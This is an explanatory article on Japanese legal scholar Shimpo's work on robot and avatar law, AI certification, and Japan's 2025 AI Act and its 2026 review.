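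The member states adopted guiding principles in November 2019. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. If states apply this principle consistently, they cannot recognize an electronic person on the battlefield.

All these statements date from 2016 to 2020, before capable AI agents were in wide use, so they are poor evidence of what Shimpo thinks about the danger today.

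### Robots that get people to obey the law

From 28 June 2019 to 31 March 2024, Shimpo led a project on the legal and social norms for robots and other systems that hold conversations. Its budget was 95.42 million yen, according to KAKEN's *Research and Development of Communicative Intelligence Systems and Legal / Social Norms*. His co-investigators were the legal scholars Koichi Nagashima and Shinichiro Harada and the philosopher Makoto Kureha.

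In this project, Shimpo's group asked whether a robot could get people to follow the law, whereas researchers normally ask how to make a robot or its user follow it. The group ran demonstration experiments with talking robots designed for this purpose and studied how the robots should behave. They also studied how a robot that passes on gossip should handle information. In a 2023 paper, Shimpo, Kazuki Sakai, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and others examined how a robot's notification affects getting people's permission to use their personal information.

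A robot that is good at this has much in common with the persuasive software in the consumer example, though its purpose is better. It also raises the liability question in a new form. Someone who loses money by following a robot's mistaken legal advice needs a person to hold responsible, and so does someone who gives up their data because a robot asked politely.

### Cybernetic avatars

Shimpo's other large project of these years deals with cybernetic avatars, which are robots or on-screen figures through which a person acts remotely. For example, someone who cannot leave home could use one to serve customers in a shop.

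The Japan Science and Technology Agency funds this work under Moonshot, a government programme for ambitious long-term research. The work falls under Moonshot's goal of freeing people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. Keio University lists Shimpo as a co-investigator from October 2020 to March 2023 on Ishiguro's project about a society where people live alongside avatars. Since October 2022 he has been principal investigator of his own project, on making avatars safe and trustworthy to use.

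At first sight an avatar solves the liability problem, because the operator can answer for it. But the customer in the shop sees only the avatar, and has to know that there is a real operator and who it is. In an article of March 2024, Shimpo proposed three checks:

- **Authenticating the operator.** The system confirms that the person at the controls is who they claim to be. This guards against someone who has stolen an employee's password.
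- **Authenticating the avatar.** The system confirms that the robot or figure is the genuine one. This guards against a copy that looks like the shop's avatar but belongs to a fraudster.
- **Certifying the link.** The system confirms that this operator really exists and is connected to this avatar. Shimpo calls this "notarisation".

The third check is necessary because an intruder could take over the connection between a genuine employee who has logged in and the shop's genuine robot, and the first two checks would still succeed. To settle a dispute afterwards, a court would need to know who was controlling the avatar at the time of the sale or accident. The Digital Agency's panel is considering identification and logs for AI agents for much the same reason.

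Knowing who is behind an avatar also matters when that person is the victim. Harada has written about court cases over abuse aimed at "virtual YouTubers", performers who appear on screen as animated characters. In one case, the court recognised an injury to the performer's own feelings.

The checks reduce operators' privacy. A record that links an operator to an avatar shows where that person was working, when and for how long, and many people may choose an avatar because they do not want to be recognised. The system could hide the operator's name from customers and release it only after an accident or a crime, but somebody would still have to hold and protect the record.

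Autonomy is a harder problem for the scheme. *Cybernetic Avatar*, an October 2024 book to which Shimpo contributed a chapter on avatars and society, covers avatars with advanced autonomous functions and a platform that connects multiple operators with multiple avatars. If one operator looks after several robots at once, the software must act alone some of the time. The certified link then proves who was supervising the robot, but not whether that person made the decision that caused the harm. The pedestrian's problem then returns, unless the law makes the operator or the provider liable for what the software does on its own.

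Shimpo's most recent Moonshot publications describe the wider programme more than they answer such questions. In July 2024 he presented the ethical, economic, environmental, legal and social issues of avatars at a robot ethics conference in Yokohama. That November he and seven co-authors published an article in *Science Robotics* on avatars for uses ranging from monitoring inside the body to social interaction. He has also begun to use the name "AI, Robot, and Avatar Law" for what he had called robot law.

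## From voluntary AI principles to binding law

From 2016 to 2019, Japanese ministries responded to AI mainly by writing voluntary principles. Shimpo took part in that work and later criticised its limits.

### Advisory committees

Shimpo was a member of the communications ministry's council on AI networks. According to his December 2019 slides, the council began in January 2016 and continued under a new name from that October. In July 2017 it published draft guidelines with nine principles for AI developers, including transparency, controllability and support for users. Guidelines for people and companies that use AI followed in August 2019. The council presented its principles as non-binding soft law.

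He also sat on the Cabinet Office's panel on AI and human society, which reported in 2017, and chaired a robot council for Kanagawa, the prefecture where his campus is. These roles show that officials wanted his advice, but not which ideas in a joint report were his.

On 9 September 2016, in a call among the leaders of his OECD working party, Shimpo said that the use of AI and robots needed basic principles. He treats this remark as the starting point for the OECD's May 2019 recommendation on AI. The immediate result was a clause in the working party's mandate about "paying due attention to emergence of new technologies", which does not mention principles. The White House and a partnership of AI companies also published on the subject in autumn 2016. Shimpo was early, but the OECD would probably have taken up the topic without him.

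According to Keio University, Shimpo served from July 2024 to March 2025 on the committee that drafted JIS Q 42001. This Japanese standard covers AI management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control its own AI, and took effect in August 2025. The committee was adopting a 2023 international standard without changing its content, so its members had little room for their own ideas.

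### The boom in principles and a draft basic law

By the end of 2019, about ten organisations in Japan had published AI principles. In the December slides, Shimpo predicted that many more would do so in 2020, and he listed 97 existing documents from governments, companies and other bodies around the world. He worried that companies would copy each other's principles as a formality, as they had done with privacy policies. A company can promise "transparency" on its website without changing its products. He also thought the spread of competing lists weakened each of them, and that there should be a single agreed set.

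In the 2020 paper, Shimpo proposed moving the principles into a basic law or, alternatively, into rules after a government decision. In Japan, a basic law sets out aims for a whole field and directs the government to pursue them, while other statutes usually impose the detailed duties.

The slides outline such a law, whose name translates as the Basic Act on Promoting the Use of Emerging Technologies. Shimpo nicknamed it the "Ematech" law. Its aims include giving everyone the benefits of new technology, making industry more competitive and reducing unequal access. The government would support research, train people, use the technology in public services and ensure its safety.

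Shimpo took the outline from Japan's basic law of 2000 on information networks and put the word "copy" in brackets next to the credit. The borrowing is a little awkward because his talk warned against copied principles. The bigger weakness is that the outline contains no duties for companies, no regulator and no penalties. He also considered legally requiring the publication of principles, but a company could meet that requirement with a copied text.

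### Why he rejected self-regulation

Shimpo later admitted that he had doubted non-binding principles for some time without knowing what should replace them. He found his answer in the EU's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act and in his own work on certifying avatars. His *AI規正論* (2023), which Keio lists in English as "The Regulation, Management and Governance of AI", sets out the plan at length.

He presented the same plan to foreign readers in "The Japanese Perspective of Regulation, Management, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in a law handbook of March 2025. The chapter makes five proposals:

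- rules for the research, development, use, sale and supply of AI
- technical standards that are mandatory in practice
- management standards for carrying out and checking the work
- a statute to support the whole system
- an AI Supervisory Authority to run it

In the 2023 paper, Shimpo argued that voluntary guidelines influence only companies that already care about the problem and have the money and staff to deal with it, while other companies read them without acting on them. The economy ministry had conceded in its own 2021 AI governance guidelines that companies might lack sufficient incentive to use a non-binding text.

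Unlike Japan's guidelines on personal data, the AI guidelines had no statute behind them when he wrote the paper, and he thought they offered only general guidance.

For support, Shimpo cited Woodrow Hartzog, an American law professor working on his avatar project, who had told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that self-regulation of AI would fail. Because Hartzog was a sympathetic colleague, his opinion adds little independent evidence. The argument about unwilling companies is stronger because it applies even if every guideline is well written.

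### How a voluntary standard becomes mandatory

Shimpo based his scheme on European product safety law. Suppose the AI in a delivery robot falls into the EU's high-risk category. Under the EU's approach, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The law sets broad requirements, such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.
2. Standards bodies turn these requirements into detailed technical specifications.
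3. The manufacturer builds the robot to the standard, and regulators then presume that it meets the corresponding requirements.
4. An outside body checks the robot where the law demands an independent assessment.
5. The manufacturer signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which it needs to sell the robot in the EU.

The manufacturer may prove in some other way that it meets the law, but that is slower and riskier than following the standard, so most manufacturers will follow it. Shimpo called this a "de facto mandatory standard". He thought critics of the EU focused so much on its risk categories that they overlooked the part that would control access to the market.

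Shimpo wanted Japan to build a similar system with its own standards. Japanese companies would otherwise have to obey European rules that they had not helped to write. He hoped for a "Kasumigaseki effect", named after Tokyo's government district and modelled on the "Brussels effect", the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world. He admitted that the odds were poor, since international standards were already well advanced.

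The paper leaves two major choices open: which AI systems the scheme would cover and what its legal basis would be. Japan could extend the PSE mark, its safety mark for electrical products, but that would leave out AI services with no hardware. It could instead pass a new AI act or create a separate mark under the law on industrial standards.

### The supervisory authority

Shimpo proposed an independent commission to supervise the use of AI by both companies and public bodies. It would write the requirements and certify products itself. He had learned from Japan's PrivacyMark seal that a private certifier can be an obstacle abroad. The EU's data protection law allows for official seals, and he had hoped that the EU and Japan would recognise each other's. He believed this never happened because a private organisation runs PrivacyMark.

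Giving one body all these jobs creates a conflict of interest. If a robot with the commission's mark injured someone, the commission would have to investigate its own decision to approve the robot. European product law reduces this problem by leaving many checks to separate assessment bodies.

He also expected trading partners to complain that the scheme was a trade barrier. He responded by connecting the scheme with Japan's international campaign for the free flow of data with trust, which also relies on standards and certification. This might help with mutual recognition, but a foreign company would still have to pay for another assessment if the Japanese standard differed from its own country's.

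### The survey of laws and the turn to certification

In July 2024 Shimpo published a survey of AI legislation in 74 countries and institutions, followed by an English version in March 2025. He looked more closely at the OECD, the G7, the United Nations and the AI Safety Summit, and at Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Peru, the UK and the US. The survey describes the direction of lawmaking, but counting laws cannot establish whether they made AI safer.

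In June 2025 he returned to physical machines with an article, listed in Keio University's *Papers*, on the overlap between the laws that apply to robots and international and Japanese standards. This overlap matters for his plan because a robot that connects to a network may already need separate approvals for its electrical parts, telecommunications equipment and radio.

By early 2026, part of the plan existed in voluntary form. Companies could have their AI management checked against JIS Q 42001, and the national accreditation body approved the first two certifiers in January. A conformity assessment group at Japan's AI Safety Institute published *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026) in April.

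A well-run company can still make a dangerous product, so a certificate for management alone is not enough. Shimpo made "integrated certification" his new goal in *AI規正論 2.0* (2026), with assessors checking the product and the company's management together. He imagined intruders taking over every self-driving car in Tokyo and sending them at the prime minister's office. He argued that a combined certificate would stop a company from blaming its product for a management failure, or the reverse.

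His avatar project tried a small part of this at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. Robots carried a certification mark with a hidden digital watermark, and visitors could photograph the mark with a phone to see the robot's certification details. This can help visitors recognise a certified robot, but it doesn't test whether certification made the robot safer.

The 2026 paper is milder in tone than the 2023 paper. Shimpo praised Japan's voluntary guidelines for AI businesses as equal to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and did not repeat his call for a supervisory authority. He had presented the authority as part of his "original" proposal in his slides *AI規正論2.0* (Shimpo, 2025).

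### Japan's AI Act and its review

Parliament passed Japan's AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act created a strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet, and required a national AI plan. It resembles Shimpo's 2019 outline much more than his certification scheme, since the Act and the outline are both mainly about promoting technology. There is no evidence that his outline influenced the Act.

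Article 7 calls on companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice. The Act has no penalties, but One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) warned in *日本の AI 法制* that companies should still take the accompanying guidelines seriously because they set the working standards of conduct.

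A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October 2026, less than 14 months after the Act came fully into force, to consider stronger rules. The government was concerned that powerful AI could endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. Shishido, who also leads the panel on AI agents, chairs the group. Shimpo is not among the seven members reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

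At that meeting, members pointed to gaps in the Act. Article 16 is written for cases where harm has already occurred, so it is unclear whether officials can demand a report when they only suspect a danger. Industry-specific laws mostly regulate the use of AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

On 11 November the group's officials presented a draft under which new binding law would be needed only where AI above a certain capability poses a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other cases.

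| | Shimpo's plan, 2023–2025 | AI Act, 2025 | Draft of 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Systems that a statute would define | AI in general | AI above a capability threshold, for specified risks |
| Duties of companies | Meet a standard and display a mark | Cooperate with government policy | Take safety measures and report to the government |
| Government powers | A commission sets requirements, certifies and supervises | Investigation, guidance and advice | Recommendations and binding orders |
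| Penalties | Not set out | None | For breaking an order |

Under an outline of 18 November, misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons would trigger the duties. Companies would face penalties only if they ignored a duty to report or an order, according to 日本時事新聞.

Shimpo and the working group both want legally binding duties, but to address different dangers. His scheme best suits a product that an assessor can test before sale, while the working group is concerned with general-purpose models that a criminal might use to plan an attack. In 2023 he dismissed as shallow the fears that AI would drive out humanity, but by 2026 he was explaining the EU's rules on models that could help make weapons or escape human control. The European approach he borrowed is weakest for the systems that now worry the Japanese government most,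 because, as he pointed out, even the EU does not require an outside assessment of general-purpose models.

### Where to set the threshold

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26. Shimpo warned in *AI規正論 2.0* that some commentators confuse FLOPs, the total number of operations, with FLOPS, the number a computer performs per second.

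For example, a computer that carries out 10^18 operations per second needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^25 operations. A slower computer reaches the same total if it runs for longer, so a company that looked only at the speed of its machines could wrongly conclude that the law did not apply to it.

At the working group's first meeting, a member expected that training would require less computation over time and said that the law should also include a measure of what a model can do. This is a sound objection to a fixed computation threshold. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, that model could fall below the threshold.

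### The case for soft law

Changing thresholds are part of a wider argument that AI changes too fast for legislation. The government published its guidelines for AI businesses in April 2024 and revised them three times by the end of March 2026. Parliament could hardly amend a statute that often. Shimpo's design partly answers this argument, because it would put the duty in the statute and leave the technical detail to standards. But standards can be slow too. The European standards bodies repeatedly missed deadlines, and the EU planned to postpone its main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Shimpo reported these delays himself and saw them as an opportunity for Japan to lead on standards.

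Supporters of soft law also fear that binding rules deter investment. Members of the working group said companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a law covered them. The AI Quality Management Initiative (2026) noted in *AI規制・法令対応情報の収集・分析* that objections to the EU's Act as too strict have grown inside and outside Europe.

Shimpo replied that many opponents confuse regulation with prohibition and cannot name an innovation that the rules would block. Critics had made similar predictions about the data protection act of 2003. He also repeated his older view that a lack of clear rules holds people back. These are reasonable points, but he offered no figures on investment. He declined to cite the articles he was attacking because his criticism was harsh, so readers cannot check whether he described them fairly.

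For *ＡＩ規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, Ryo Ogawa (2024) interviewed companies and surveyed citizens, and found broad support in both groups for stricter rules where the risks are greater. This is some evidence that businesses would accept regulation, though a company can agree that rules should match risks and still prefer guidelines to penalties.

The hardest problem for binding law is enforcement abroad. If Japan cannot make foreign developers comply, its own companies bear the costs of compliance while the danger remains. Shimpo's answer was to control access to the market by requiring foreign manufacturers to have the mark before they could sell robots in Japan. This works for goods that pass through a port or a shop, but less well for an online service, and hardly at all for a model that anyone can download and whose developer may be unknown. Japan's market is also smaller than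 the EU's, so a foreign company could more easily decide to stay away.

The outline of 18 November would also apply the new duties to foreign companies. Officials could put real pressure on a developer with an office and customers in Japan, but one with neither could ignore an order as easily as it can now ignore a guideline.
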